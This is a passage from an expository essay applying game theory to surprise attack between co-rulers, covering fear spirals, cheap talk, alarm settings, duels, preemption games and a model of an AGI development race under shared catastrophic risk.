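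Schelling found the same pattern when he let the players move in turn, with some chance of a mistaken attack at every turn. Either nobody chooses to attack, or whoever moves first attacks at once. A 2 per cent chance of a mistaken attack at each turn adds up to about 50 per cent over thirty-five turns, so a risk that rulers could ignore for one tense week might be too much for a lifetime of ruling together. His payoffs depend only on how the game ends, and rulers who also valued the peaceful years before then would accept a higher total risk.

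One odd consequence of the model is that a co-ruler can gain by giving up her own ability to surprise a more dangerous partner. Suppose Bruno's chance is 0.6 and Ada's is 0.2. She can expect 0.12 from restraint and 0.2 from attack, so she attacks, he does too, and both end up with 0. Part of her motive is the hope of catching him unprepared. If her drones could not surprise him even when she tried, a lone attack would bring her 0, restraint would bring her 0.08, and both would hold back. Schelling compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault, where if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

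Schelling found that fear could grow step by step if rulers acted on nervousness instead of calculation. Suppose that each ruler has a 10 per cent chance of attacking even without fear of the other, and that nervousness adds half of the other's chance. Ada's 10 per cent raises Bruno's to 15, which raises hers to 17.5, and both settle at 20. If nervousness adds nine-tenths instead of half, both chances rise to 100. Because these rulers become more likely to attack without ever making a decision, Schelling asked whether rational players could respond to danger in the same gradual way. A group might, if Ada needs a majority vote to attack from a war council whose members tolerate different levels of danger and whose attendance depends partly on luck. Her chance of winning the vote then rises smoothly with the danger. Schelling also found that a single calculating ruler can behave like this if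 her warning system is imperfect, because greater danger gives her reason to let the system react to weaker evidence, which makes a mistaken attack more likely.

### From two kinds of ruler to many

Fear does not grow in Schelling's first model, where both rulers know the odds exactly, and keeping their motives private is not enough to change that. Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse a game in which each side is either peaceable, with the preferences of a stag hunt, or an outright aggressor, who would attack even if certain that the other side would not. Neither side can see which kind the other is. Restraint still depends on a threshold, the break-even belief. It is possible if each side's doubt about the other is below that belief, and impossible if either doubt is above it. The break-even belief is 0.4 in the previous section's running example. If Bruno suspected with probability 0.5 that Ada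 was an outright aggressor, both would attack, even if everyone knew that Bruno was peaceable. He would attack out of fear, and she would attack because she could predict his attack.

If a few rulers are outright aggressors and all the others are peaceable, fear does not spread. The aggressors do not frighten the peaceable rulers enough to make them attack, and there is nobody in between whom they might frighten. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models rulers who differ by degrees, so some are almost aggressors and others are only slightly calmer than those.

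The version of the game in their later article on the Hobbesian trap is the easiest to follow. Each ruler has a private cost of attacking, c, which covers everything that makes an attack unwelcome, such as the expense, the danger and a bad conscience. Attacking a rival who holds back brings a gain μ, and a ruler who holds back while the rival attacks loses d. With μ = 1 and d = 5, the payoffs of a ruler whose cost is c are:

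| | Rival shows restraint | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruler shows restraint** | 0 | −5 |
| **Ruler attacks** | 1 − c | −c |

A ruler whose cost is below 1 is an outright aggressor, who would attack even if certain of not being attacked. A ruler whose cost is above 5 is a committed dove, who would hold back even if certain of being attacked. Rulers with costs between 1 and 5 want to do whatever the other does. Their break-even belief is (c − 1)/4, so a ruler with a cost of 2 attacks if he thinks the chance of being attacked is above 25 per cent, and a ruler with a cost of 4 attacks only if he thinks it is above 75 per cent.

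Ada knows her own cost but not Bruno's. She knows only that his is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum, c̄. Bruno knows the same about hers.

### The spiral, round by round

Suppose first that c̄ is 10. One possible ruler in ten has a cost below 1 and will attack whatever happens, so everyone else must expect an attack with a probability of at least 10 per cent. Rulers with a cost below 1.4 have a break-even belief lower than that, so they attack too. Attackers now make up 14 per cent of possible rulers, which leads anyone with a cost below 1.56 to attack and raises the share to 15.6 per cent, and so on. The increases shrink quickly, and the total settles at about 17 per cent.

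The same reasoning applies if c̄ is 6 or 4.9, but the additions are larger. The table gives the share of possible rulers who attack after each round.

| Round | c̄ = 10 | c̄ = 6 | c̄ = 4.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (outright aggressors only) | 10% | 17% | 20% |
| 2 | 14% | 28% | 37% |
| 3 | 16% | 35% | 51% |
| 4 | 16% | 40% | 62% |
| 8 | 17% | 48% | 89% |
| 12 | 17% | 50% | 100% |

This is the fear spiral, in which doubt about a few outright aggressors leads ever more peaceable rulers to attack. The last two columns begin only three or four points apart but end at 50 and 100 per cent. When c̄ is 4.9, all possible rulers attack, although four in five would have kept the peace with a partner they trusted.

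The final share can also be found without counting rounds. Let x̂ be the cost at which a ruler is exactly undecided, so that everyone with a lower cost attacks. The chance that the rival attacks is then x̂/c̄. The undecided ruler expects to lose d × x̂/c̄ by waiting. By attacking she pays x̂ and gains μ if the rival holds back, which has probability 1 − x̂/c̄. Setting the two results equal gives

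x̂ = μ + (x̂/c̄)(d − μ), and therefore x̂ = μc̄ / (c̄ − (d − μ)).

For c̄ = 10 this is 10/6, or about 1.67, and 17 per cent of costs are below it. For c̄ = 6 it is 3, which is half the range. For c̄ = 4.9 it is 5.4, above the highest possible cost, so everyone attacks. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the game has no other equilibrium.

Peace requires both rulers to hold back, so two rulers drawn from the first group keep the peace 69 per cent of the time, and two from the second group 25 per cent. If only outright aggressors ever attacked, the first pair would keep the peace 81 per cent of the time and the second pair 69 per cent.

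Nobody in this account makes a mistake. A ruler who attacks in the eighth round is right about how many others will attack, and is better off than if she had waited. But the result depends on how many rounds of the argument rulers follow. If they stopped after three, about half of the rulers in the third group would attack, instead of all of them.

### What stops the spiral

The three groups differ in how many committed doves they contain, meaning rulers whose costs are above 5 and who will hold back even if they are sure of an attack. Half of all possible rulers are committed doves when c̄ is 10, one in six when c̄ is 6, and none when c̄ is 4.9. Knowing that some possible rivals will never attack limits how much a ruler needs to fear, so the calmer rulers can hold back. Baliga and Sjöström's 2009 article on payoff uncertainty describes a benign spiral that starts from the doves. Rulers who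 are almost doves hold back because the rival might be a dove, which reassures slightly less calm rulers in turn. This spiral meets the spiral of fear somewhere in the middle.

A small share of doves does not prevent most attacks. If c̄ is 5.5, doves make up 9 per cent of possible rulers, but two-thirds of all possible rulers still attack. The question for Ada is whether Bruno might be someone who would let her destroy him rather than strike first. There may be few or no such people among those who have fought their way to the top of a government and whose lives may depend on the choice.

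Without any doves, the number of outright aggressors hardly affects the outcome. If c̄ stays at 4.9 and the gain from surprise, μ, is cut to 0.05, only one possible ruler in a hundred is an outright aggressor. The spiral then grows by only about one percentage point a round at first, but nothing stops it, and everyone attacks by round 69.

The spiral could also halt because few rulers are close to being aggressors. In Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 article, it spreads to every ruler if, at every cost c of attacking, d times the share of rulers with a lower cost is at least c. That product is what a ruler with cost c expects to lose by waiting if everyone with a lower cost attacks. When all costs up to 4.9 are equally likely, the condition holds everywhere. But suppose low costs are scarce, with only 1 per cent of rulers having a cost below 0.49 and only 4 per cent a cost below 0.98. If μ is 0.49,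 outright aggressors are again one in a hundred. There is now an equilibrium of restraint in which just 1.2 per cent of rulers attack, although mutual attack is still an equilibrium. Ada therefore needs to know how many of the people she might be dealing with are nearly ready to attack, more than how many are determined to.

The spiral also needs doubt on both sides. When μ = 1 and c̄ = 4.9, everyone attacks, but this changes if Bruno's cost is publicly known to be 3. There is a 20 per cent chance that Ada is an outright aggressor, so he expects to lose about 1 by waiting and, on balance, about 2.2 by attacking. He therefore waits. Ada can work this out, so she attacks only if she is an outright aggressor, and the chance of an attack falls from 100 per cent to 20. This is Schelling's result again, because both rulers now know Bruno's motives.

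### Talk that costs nothing

Ada could telephone Bruno and tell him that she means no harm. Economists call such a message cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. But a ruler who is about to attack would send the same message. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that this makes communication especially difficult in a stag hunt.

Baliga and Sjöström show that talk can still work. They also prove that the obvious arrangement, in which dangerous rulers sound threatening and peaceable ones sound friendly, always ends in a fight if, without talk, the spiral would draw in everyone. The most dangerous rulers would never send a threatening message, because it would put the rival on guard.

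In the arrangement that does work, the rulers in the middle give themselves away. Suppose that d is 5, that costs are evenly spread between 0 and 2.5, and that μ is 0.025, which makes one ruler in a hundred an outright aggressor. Without talk, the spiral takes in everyone by the seventh round. Now let both rulers send a message at the same moment, either "dove" or "hawk", before they decide whether to attack. Solving the two economists' equations for these numbers divides the rulers into three groups:

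| Group | Cost of attacking | Share of rulers | Message | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | below 0.18 | 7% | dove | always |
| Fairly tough | 0.18 to 0.46 | 11% | hawk | only if the other said "dove" |
| Peaceable | above 0.46 | 81% | dove | only if the other said "hawk" |

If both say "hawk", each learns that the other is not an outright aggressor, and they leave each other alone. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both attack. If both say "dove", peaceable rulers hold back and very tough ones attack. With these messages, two rulers chosen at random keep the peace 68 per cent of the time instead of never. If outright aggressors are one in a thousand, the figure is 88 per cent, and it approaches 100 as aggressors become rarer.

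Very tough rulers falsely send "dove" messages, but the system still works because they are few. After two "dove" messages, a peaceable ruler knows that the other is either peaceable or very tough, and the chance of the latter is about 8 per cent. Even the most nervous peaceable ruler holds back, because her break-even belief is almost 9 per cent. Without the messages, she would have had to consider everyone less peaceable than herself, who make up more than 18 per cent of possible rivals, and she would have attacked. Because the fairly tough rulers declare themselves, fear does not spread through them to her.

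These rulers say "hawk" because they care most about avoiding a mismatch. Consider a ruler with a cost of 0.3. Her expected payoff is −0.27 if she says "hawk", which always leads her to do the same as her rival. It is −0.28 if she says "dove" and attacks, and −0.39 if she says "dove" and holds back. A very tough ruler minds fighting less and prefers to say "dove" and attack, while a peaceable one minds it more and prefers to say "dove" and hold back, gambling that her rival will too. Baliga and Sjöström point out that any talk that prevents an otherwise certain fight must sometimes let outright aggressors attack trusting rivals, since the aggressors will not warn them.

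They find all three kinds of speaker in the history of arms control. In 1912 Britain sincerely sought to avoid a naval race with Germany, and Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for the following year, which the Germans refused. Hitler signed a naval agreement in 1935 he did not intend to keep. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and later concluded successful arms control agreements with it. These cases fit the categories, but they do not show that the leaders made the calculation in the model, or that Reagan's harsh words helped him reach his agreements.

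### Where talk fails

The margin that keeps the fairly tough rulers honest is small, 0.27 against 0.28 in the example, and it disappears as outright aggressors become more common. With these costs, the three-way division is impossible once outright aggressors exceed about 3.7 per cent. If costs are evenly spread, it is impossible at any d once they exceed 12.5 per cent. Outright aggressors made up 20 per cent of the group with c̄ = 4.9 and μ = 1, so this kind of talk could not have helped there. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that a mediator might sometimes succeed where direct talk fails, but they leave the question open.

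Talk may fail even where it could work, because rulers who expect each other's messages to be empty have no reason to listen to them or to choose them with care. Rulers may also divide into three groups in another way, with a much larger middle group, and then keep the peace only about half the time even when outright aggressors are extremely rare.

The economists built their 2004 model for arms races, and warn that their conclusions about talk do not apply to starting a war if the advantage of striking first is large. Most rulers would then be outright aggressors, because they would benefit from attacking even a peaceful rival. A co-ruler who could seize the whole government in one night might well be in that position. Talk also cannot prevent a force from attacking by mistake, because the mistake does not depend on its owner's intentions.

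The doubt discussed so far is about motives. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay 2013) studies doubt about the situation that both sides share. Each of two countries has its own slightly inaccurate reading of how much a surprise attack would achieve, so neither can be sure whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. As in the previous section's model of private estimates, both sides attack, however favourable their readings, if the preemptive motive, W − S, is larger than R − F, the loss from attacking a peaceful rival.

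Acharya and Ramsay then let the two sides talk. They prove that if only one side may speak, no finite list of messages makes any difference, however closely the two readings agree. If both may speak and each has two messages to choose from, talk still fails when R − F is less than a seventh of W − S. The one-sided result covers the running example, where R − F = 20 and W − S = 30, but the two-sided result does not. Acharya and Ramsay say the one-seventh limit may be stricter than necessary, so nobody has settled whether two-way talk could preserve the arrangement in the example.

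What rulers want from talking depends on what they doubt. When motives vary, some rulers care more than others about matching what the rival does, which gives them a reason to show that they differ from the rest. When the doubt is about the weapons, nobody has that reason, and everyone who plans to attack wants to reassure the rival. Acharya and Ramsay think that the First World War grew out of doubt about the balance between attack and defence, whereas the approach to the Second depended on what Germany wanted. For Ada and Bruno, the question of whether her drones could disable his robots before they moved would be a doubt about weapons, and if neither knew the answer, assurances of friendship would not settle it.

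### Rulers who have known each other for years

The fear spiral assumes that rulers' motives are independent, so Ada cannot infer Bruno's cost of attacking from her own. Baliga and Sjöström defend this assumption for countries by arguing that a leader's costs depend on psychology, morals and domestic politics, which differ between leaders. Much of this is also true of co-rulers. Bruno has his own debts, faith and plans for his son. But co-rulers usually came to power together, by the same means, and have watched each other ever since, so their motives are less likely to be independent than those of two strangers.

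Common origins make motives similar. If Ada and Bruno both rose by betraying the previous government, Ada may reason that he is probably much like her. In 2009, Baliga and Sjöström dropped the assumption that rulers' motives are independent and found that similarity can either strengthen or weaken the spiral of fear. A ruler who is close to being an aggressor suspects that the rival is too, which strengthens the spiral at its start. But the calmer a ruler is, the less dangerous she expects the rival to be, which weakens the spiral further along. A ruler who knows she is tempted to attack will therefore tend to be afraid, while one who is not tempted will tend to trust, perhaps too much.

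Rulers who have known each other for a long time also have reputations. In the group with c̄ = 10, suppose everyone regards Bruno as slightly more aggressive than Ada, believing that his cost lies between 0 and 10 and hers between 0.5 and 10.5. In equilibrium, Ada attacks if her cost is below 1.57 and Bruno if his is below 1.43. If both costs are 1.5, Ada attacks and Bruno does not, even though she has the gentler reputation, because she has more to fear from him than he has from her. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that the analysis is the same whether or not the suspicion is accurate, as long as both sides know that it exists.

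The years matter most because they narrow the range of what Ada thinks possible. Suppose that both rulers know that both costs lie between 2 and 4, again with μ = 1 and d = 5. Neither is an outright aggressor, so the spiral cannot start, and restraint is an equilibrium. It remains one even if there is a 5 per cent chance that one of them has deceived everybody, because the more easily frightened ruler would need a doubt of at least 25 per cent before attacking. When rulers know each other this well, a small doubt stays small, as in Schelling's model. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium, as in any stag hunt, but nothing pushes them towards it.

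Rulers must also know how their own moves looked to the other side. Acemoglu and Wolitzky model two sides that meet repeatedly and take turns moving first, where a peaceful first move sometimes looks hostile to the other side. If both sides can see how the move looked, two peaceable rulers eventually learn what the other is like and keep the peace from then on, because a ruler who was misread knows it and can try again. If only the observer knows how the move looked, two peaceable rulers can end up in permanent conflict, and this can remain quite likely even when misreadings are very rare. Suppose that Ada pulls her drones back as a gesture of peace and Bruno mistakes this for preparation to attack. He responds with a hostile step, and she cannot tell whether he misread her or is hostile.

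A first strike between co-rulers would end their dealings, so the endless conflict in this model corresponds to lesser acts, such as holding back money, arresting an aide or moving robots to a depot. Over the years, such acts raise each ruler's estimate of the danger until a small incident is enough to start the fight. Long acquaintance makes co-rulers safer if they tell each other how their moves have looked and believe each other's accounts. If they keep their suspicions to themselves, Ada and Bruno may each have a detailed but mistaken picture of the other after twenty years together.

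## Warning, false alarms and the moment of attack

Ada does not want her safety to depend on guesses about Bruno's character, so she installs sensors around his depot and links them to her drones. If the sensors show his robots heading for her house, the drones take off. The sensors may miss a real attack, or they may register a delivery of spare parts as an attack, in which case her drones strike Bruno when he was not attacking.

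Schelling built his final model of surprise attack on two errors a warning system can make, missing a real attack and raising a false alarm. The chance of a mistaken attack, which was fixed earlier, now depends on how each side sets its alarm. His example was a system that may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. Spending more on the system can reduce both errors, but with any given equipment, a ruler who requires less evidence before launching will miss fewer attacks and launch by mistake more often.

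### Two alarms that make each other worse

Take Schelling's payoffs, multiplied by 100: mutual restraint is worth 100, a successful surprise 50, an open fight 0, and being caught off guard −50. Suppose that each ruler has a 20 per cent chance of attacking without good reason, whatever the alarms do. Each can also choose between two alarm settings:

| Setting | Real attacks it catches | Chance that it launches a mistaken attack |
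|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 2% |
| Jumpy | 90% | 8% |

An attack leads to an open fight if the alarm detects it and succeeds as a surprise if the alarm misses it. The total chance that Ada's force attacks without reason is 21.6 per cent with the cautious alarm and 26.4 per cent with the jumpy one.

Suppose that Ada chooses the jumpy alarm and Bruno the cautious one. The chance that neither attacks is 0.736 × 0.784, which contributes 57.7 to her expected payoff. The chance that only she attacks and his alarm misses it adds 5.2. The chance that only he attacks and her alarm misses it takes away 0.8. Her total is 62.1. The same calculation for every combination gives:

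| | Bruno's alarm is cautious | Bruno's alarm is jumpy |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada's alarm is cautious** | 61.5, 61.5 | 53.3, 62.1 |
| **Ada's alarm is jumpy** | 62.1, 53.3 | 54.2, 54.2 |

Ada and Bruno each do slightly better with the jumpy alarm, whatever the other chooses. Both therefore choose it and get 54.2, instead of the 61.5 they would get if neither did. Their choice of alarms is a prisoner's dilemma, although their choice of whether to attack is a stag hunt. The chance that at least one force attacks rises from 38.5 to 45.8 per cent, though neither ruler has become more hostile or decided to strike.

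This happens because Bruno suffers much of the harm from Ada's false alarms. When her drones take off by mistake, she may at least catch him unprepared, while he gets the worst outcome in the game. She weighs the extra protection against her own share of the damage and ignores his.

Schelling also considered rulers who keep adjusting their alarms to the danger they observe. As with his nervous rulers, each side's response provokes the other's, and the process either settles down or keeps escalating. But he noticed that the better Bruno's alarm becomes, the more often a mistaken launch by Ada will end in an open fight instead of an easy win, so she has more reason to avoid one. If this effect is strong enough, she makes her own alarm less sensitive as his improves.

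### A bargain that nobody can check

If the rulers are equally likely to attack without reason, the best bargain for both is to have no alarms. Each would then expect 64. But if Ada secretly installed a cautious alarm while Bruno kept the bargain, she would expect 67.4.

Bruno would have trouble catching her in a breach. He can count her sensors, but the launch threshold is mostly a decision about how long she will wait to be sure and what risk she will accept in a crisis, and she can change it after his inspectors leave. Schelling added that any breach that has an effect leads to war, so the injured party never gets to sue for damages.

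A ban on all alarms would be easier to inspect than a limit on their sensitivity, but it is safe only if rulers value peace more than a successful surprise attack. Suppose that peace is worth 100, a successful surprise 150 and a detected attack nothing. Without alarms, each ruler would attack a rival who trusted them. An alarm that catches more than a third of attacks brings the attacker's expected gain below 100, so restraint is again the better choice. The rulers then need the alarms and must accept some mistaken launches.

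If Bruno is much more likely than Ada to attack without reason, she may prefer that both keep their alarms, and he would have to compensate her for giving hers up. To negotiate the compensation, he would have to admit that he might attack for no good reason. Schelling thought governments would find such an admission politically difficult. A co-ruler would find it even harder, because Carla would hear of it too.

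### Buying the other partner a padlock

Because the settings are hidden, Schelling looked for remedies that both sides can see. A ruler can make her own force visibly ill-suited to surprise attack. Ada might move her drones to a base an hour's flight from the capital, or store their batteries in a building that Bruno's people can watch. She can also pay for Bruno's defenses.

Suppose that both rulers have jumpy alarms and each expects a payoff of 54.2. Ada now buys Bruno better sensors, which detect 90 per cent of attacks and trigger a mistaken launch only 2 per cent of the time. Bruno becomes harder to surprise, but Ada's payoff rises because his robots are less likely to attack her by accident. She also has less to fear and less to gain from a mistaken launch, so she does best to return her own alarm to the cautious setting. She then expects 58.1 and he expects 64.9, so she benefits if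 the sensors cost her less than about four points.

Better equipment does not always help. Schelling warned that some improvements could lead their owner to choose a setting that produces more false alarms. Bruno may also distrust sensors supplied by Ada, the person they are meant to watch. Ada could instead give him the money and let him choose the supplier.

### When to shoot

So far the rulers have chosen only whether to attack. An alarm matters because an attack happens at a particular moment, so they must also choose when. Schelling remarked that his problem was related to an older one, the duel, in which the players are certain to shoot and choose only when. According to Alpern and Howard (2017), in *A Short Solution to the Many-Player Silent Duel with Arbitrary Consolation Prize*, mathematicians at RAND studied such games of timing intensively between 1948 and 1952, in memoranda that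 RAND sometimes declassified only years later.

Two duellists walk towards each other, each with one bullet. The chance that a shot hits, t, rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at point-blank range. Each wants to wait for a better shot but fears that the other will shoot first.

*Three Way Duels* (Ha, 2019), a bachelor's thesis at Delft that follows Samuel Karlin's 1959 textbook, works out when two duellists should fire if each can hear the other's shot. If Ada fires first at time t, she wins with probability t. If she misses, Bruno knows that her gun is empty, so he walks up and kills her. If Bruno fires first at t, she wins if he misses, which has probability 1 − t. Each would therefore rather the other fired first while t is below one half, but wants to fire just before the other once t is above one half. As a result, both fire at t = 1/2.

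If one is a worse shot than the other, both fire when their chances of hitting add up to 1. If Bruno's accuracy is t² and Ada's is still t, this happens when t is about 0.62. She then has a 62 per cent chance of hitting, and he has a 38 per cent chance. She has the advantage, but he cannot improve his chances by firing earlier or later.

### Shots that nobody hears

If both duellists have silent guns, neither knows whether the other has fired and missed, so firing when the chance of a hit reaches one half no longer works. If Ada does so, Bruno can fire a moment earlier. He hits her about half the time. In about a quarter of cases he misses and she hits him, and in the remaining quarter both miss, so she loses about twice as often as she wins.

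Any fixed moment has the same weakness, so she has to choose hers at random. She draws a firing time between t = 1/3 and t = 1 with density 1/(4t³). The density falls from 6.75 at t = 1/3 to 0.25 at t = 1, so she is more likely to fire early in this range than late.

The formula comes from requiring that Bruno cannot profit by choosing one moment over another, and Ha checks that it meets this requirement. If Bruno fires at any t from one third onwards, he and Ada each win with probability (1 + t)/4. At t = 1/2, each wins three times in eight, and both miss in the other quarter of cases. If he fires before one third, she wins more often than he does. He can therefore do no better than to choose his own time in the same way.

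Ada's average accuracy when she fires is still one half, but five times in eight she fires earlier than she would with an audible gun. An early shot is less dangerous to her because Bruno no longer learns from a miss that her gun is empty. Ada can also no longer take reassurance from silence. With audible guns, she would know that Bruno still had his bullet and had chosen not to use it, but with silent guns he may already have tried to kill her. Carla's cyber force could put the others in this position, because if she tries to disable Bruno's robots and fails, he may never learn of it.

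The duellists start far apart, but co-rulers often live in one city and post guards in the same buildings. Ha also solves the silent duel for players who begin with some chance of hitting. If that chance is below one third, the solution is the same as when they begin with none. If it is 0.4, each player fires immediately with probability 62.5 per cent, and otherwise waits for a random time at which the chance of hitting is between 0.5 and 1. If it is above one half, both fire immediately.

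These results assume that a duel both players survive is worth no more to them than one in which both die. Yanovskaya's *Duel*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, sets out the standard version, in which a player gains 1 for killing the opponent, loses 1 for being killed, and gets 0 in every other case. In the terms used for co-rulers, R and W are both 0 and F is 1, so everyone has a predatory motive. The duel is therefore a guide to when rulers who have already given up on peace should attack, but not to whether they should have given up on it.

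### Leading, following and waiting

Economists have studied rivals who each choose when to act and may gain if they all wait. In *Continuous-time Games of Timing*, Laraki, Solan and Vieille (2003) call these preemption games when each player would rather act first, and distinguish them from duels, in which a player who fires first may miss and lose.

The standard example is business competition. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) analyses two firms deciding when to adopt an invention. *Innovation in a generalized timing game* (Smirnov and Wait, 2013) describes the problem with two curves, which show a firm's payoff at each date from leading (moving first) and from following (letting the rival move first). A firm that moves very early pays too much for a poor technology, so following is better at first and leading is better later.

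If a firm planned to wait until leading was most profitable, its rival would move slightly earlier, so the firm would move earlier still. The planned date would keep moving forward until it reached the first date at which leading and following are worth the same, because before then neither firm wants to go first. One firm moves at that date, and neither gains anything from the race to be first. Fudenberg and Tirole proved that the threat of preemption equalises two rivals' payoffs in this way.

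They also found that if the gain from moving first is small enough, there is another equilibrium in which both firms adopt late, which is better for both.

The same reasoning applies to rulers if a ruler may hold off forever. Suppose Ada and Bruno are each developing a weapon that could disable the other's force, and its chance of working rises from 0 to 1 over ten years. If an attack works, the attacker takes everything and the victim gets 0. If it fails, the victim strikes back and takes everything. At any date, continued restraint is worth 100 to each. The table shows what leading and following are worth if taking everything is worth 80, and if it is worth 130.

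| Chance that the weapon works | Leading, prize of 80 | Following, prize of 80 | Leading, prize of 130 | Following, prize of 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24 | 56 | 39 | 91 |
| 50% | 40 | 40 | 65 | 65 |
| 70% | 56 | 24 | 91 | 39 |
| 80% | 64 | 16 | 104 | 26 |
| 100% | 80 | 0 | 130 | 0 |

With the prize of 80, leading is never worth as much as restraint, even with a perfect weapon, so waiting indefinitely is an equilibrium. Attacking at the 50 per cent date is also an equilibrium, because if each ruler expects the other to strike as soon as leading is better than following, neither can gain by waiting past that date. Both then end up with 40.

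With the prize of 130, attacking first becomes better than restraint once the weapon works more than 77 per cent of the time. Ada would attack then, even if she trusted Bruno completely. Bruno knows this, so he would attack when the chance of success is 76 per cent, which is worth about 99 to him, rather than be the victim a little later. Ada would therefore attack before that, and the same reasoning moves the first attack back to when the chance is 50 per cent. Each can then expect 65, and the arrangement ends years before either could have gained by breaking it.

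Waiting indefinitely is therefore an equilibrium only if restraint is worth at least as much as attacking first at every date. The static game required only that R be at least as large as F today, but here R must also be at least as large as any future F that the rulers can foresee. A new weapon can therefore lead to fighting while it is still unreliable, if both sides expect it to improve enough to raise F above R.

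In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's work on private estimates, a small difference between what two rulers observe can destroy the equilibrium that is better for both. This is a reason to be cautious about Fudenberg and Tirole's view that players with several equilibria would naturally settle on the one that is best for all of them, and about Schelling's similar assumption about his rational players.

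Both rulers may also attack at the same moment. Riedel and Steg (2014), in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, consider this risk a central feature of such games and note that modellers often remove it, for example with a coin toss. Smirnov and Wait, for instance, assume that if two firms choose the same moment, one is picked at random to go first and the other can reconsider. Two firms launching telephones might have time to reconsider, but two AI-controlled forces that strike within seconds would not.

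Laraki and colleagues show the effect of such collisions with a game in which two players can grab a dollar. If only one grabs it, he gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both grab at once, each loses 1. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each player grabs with probability one half in every round, so a third of games end in a collision and the players gain nothing on average. This resembles chicken, because a player who expects the other to grab does better by holding back. If W is greater than S, as in a stag hunt, the prospect of a collision gives a ruler no such reason to wait.

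### A race in which everyone shares the ruin

David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026) that rulers would not necessarily stop racing even if a mistake could destroy them all. He writes about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every kind of human mental work.

In Tan's model, two equal rivals care only about expected payoffs, and the first to deploy AGI takes nearly the whole prize. The system may escape its makers' control and ruin both rivals, but the chance that it is safe grows with the time spent on research. Each rival compares the expected payoff of deploying first with that of following.

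Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment reduces the leader's payoff by 10, the chance of safety is one half, and ruin reduces each side's payoff by 300. The leader expects to gain 50 from the prize, lose 150 from the risk of ruin and lose 10 from deployment, for a total of −110. The follower gets no prize but bears the same risk, for a total of −150. Leading is better by 40. If ruin reduces each payoff by 3,000 instead, the totals are −1,460 and −1,500, and leading is still better by 40. The size of the loss from ruin does not affect the difference, because waiting does not protect a ruler from a rival's failure.

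With these numbers, a rival prefers leading to following whenever the prize is above 20, but deployment has positive expected value for the leader only if the prize is above 320. Tan calls the gap between these thresholds the "suicide region", because there each side rushes to deploy a system that it expects to do it more harm than good. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger. If the loss from ruin is 3,000, the upper threshold rises to 3,020 while the lower one stays at 20.

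Rulers race faster when they believe they are more careful than their rivals. If Ada thinks that her system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and Bruno's only 40 per cent, leading is worth a further tenth of the cost of ruin to her, or 30 in the first example. This advantage grows with the cost of ruin, so she becomes more eager to lead as she fears catastrophe more.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country survives if neither side launches a nuclear first strike, so he sets the payoff from waiting at about 0. A country risks retaliation only if it chooses to attack, so the cost of ruin does not cancel. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only if the prize were above 320, and the threshold would rise with the damage. If the victim could almost certainly strike back, so that an attack had a 10 per cent chance of success, the threshold would be 2,800.

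The nuclear and AGI cases differ mainly in what Tan compares with attacking. In the nuclear case, a country that waits keeps the peace. In the AGI case, it loses the race, and the model contains no payoff for a world in which neither side deploys. Suppose that such a world is worth 0 to each. Then deploying against a rival who would have waited leaves a side 110 worse off than waiting, so the size of the catastrophe matters to any side that is not already sure its rival will deploy. If both rush and each is equally likely to get there first, each can expect −130, which is only 20 better than waiting while the rival deploys. Deploying is therefore the better choice only if a side puts the chance that its rival will deploy above 110 / (110 + 20), or about 85 per cent. If ruin is set at −3,000, that threshold rises to almost 99 per cent.

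Tan considers this alternative in discussing a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, where rivals choose whether to race at all and restraint can be stable if the possible disaster is large enough. He replies that his own game begins when the race is under way and each side takes its rival's acceleration for granted. Another argument supports his position. Research makes AGI safer over time, so deploying it may one day be worth more than leaving the world as it is. Expecting that day could bring the race forward, just as the prize of 130 did for Ada and Bruno.

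### Which of these assumptions fit co-rulers

Tan's assumption that the winner takes nearly everything fits co-rulers well, since the loser of a palace coup may lose office, fortune and life. It would fit less well if the loser could count on a share. In the first example in Tan's model, the follower must get about 48 per cent of the prize to keep either side from deploying earlier than is best for both together. Tan suggests treaties to guarantee such a share, but co-rulers have no court that could make the winner hand it over. His other proposal, a large deposit that a developer would forfeit for deploying an uncertified system, has the same problem. To be fully effective, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of ruin, which he concedes is impossible in practice.

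Shared ruin fits only some attacks. If Ada's drones might get out of control and burn down the capital, Bruno would suffer whether or not he attacked too. If they would destroy only his depot, only Bruno would be harmed, and the ordinary payoffs F and S describe the case better.

The assumption that fits co-rulers worst is that restraint has no payoff. Ada and Bruno already have an arrangement worth keeping, and if it is worth more to each than even a safe and complete victory, a future weapon need not tempt either of them to attack. Rivals in a technological race may have nothing comparable. Co-rulers would come to resemble such rivals if their arrangement lost its value, or if each became convinced that the other was about to strike.

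Inspection can delay an attack. Tan argues that if rivals can verify that neither is close to deployment, they can take more care. But the same inspections will eventually show that one side is nearly ready, and the other may then rush to deploy whatever it has. If Bruno's inspectors report that Ada's new weapon will work within a month, he has up to a month to attack before it is ready.

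## Three or more rulers

The calculations so far have mostly left out Carla because most models of surprise attack have two players. NSI's *Tri-polar Deterrence*, an essay on a world with three major nuclear powers, points out that deterrence theorists concentrated on pairs and argues that this focus now needs adjusting. A third ruler adds another possible attacker and another opponent for any attacker to defeat. She can also gain by staying out of a fight between the other two, which gives them a reason not to start one but gives her a reason to provoke it.

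### More people to fear, more people to defeat

With a break-even belief of 0.4, Ada can tolerate a 0.4 chance of attack from Bruno if he is her only rival. Now suppose that there are n rulers, and that each of Ada's rivals attacks with probability q, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of them attacks is

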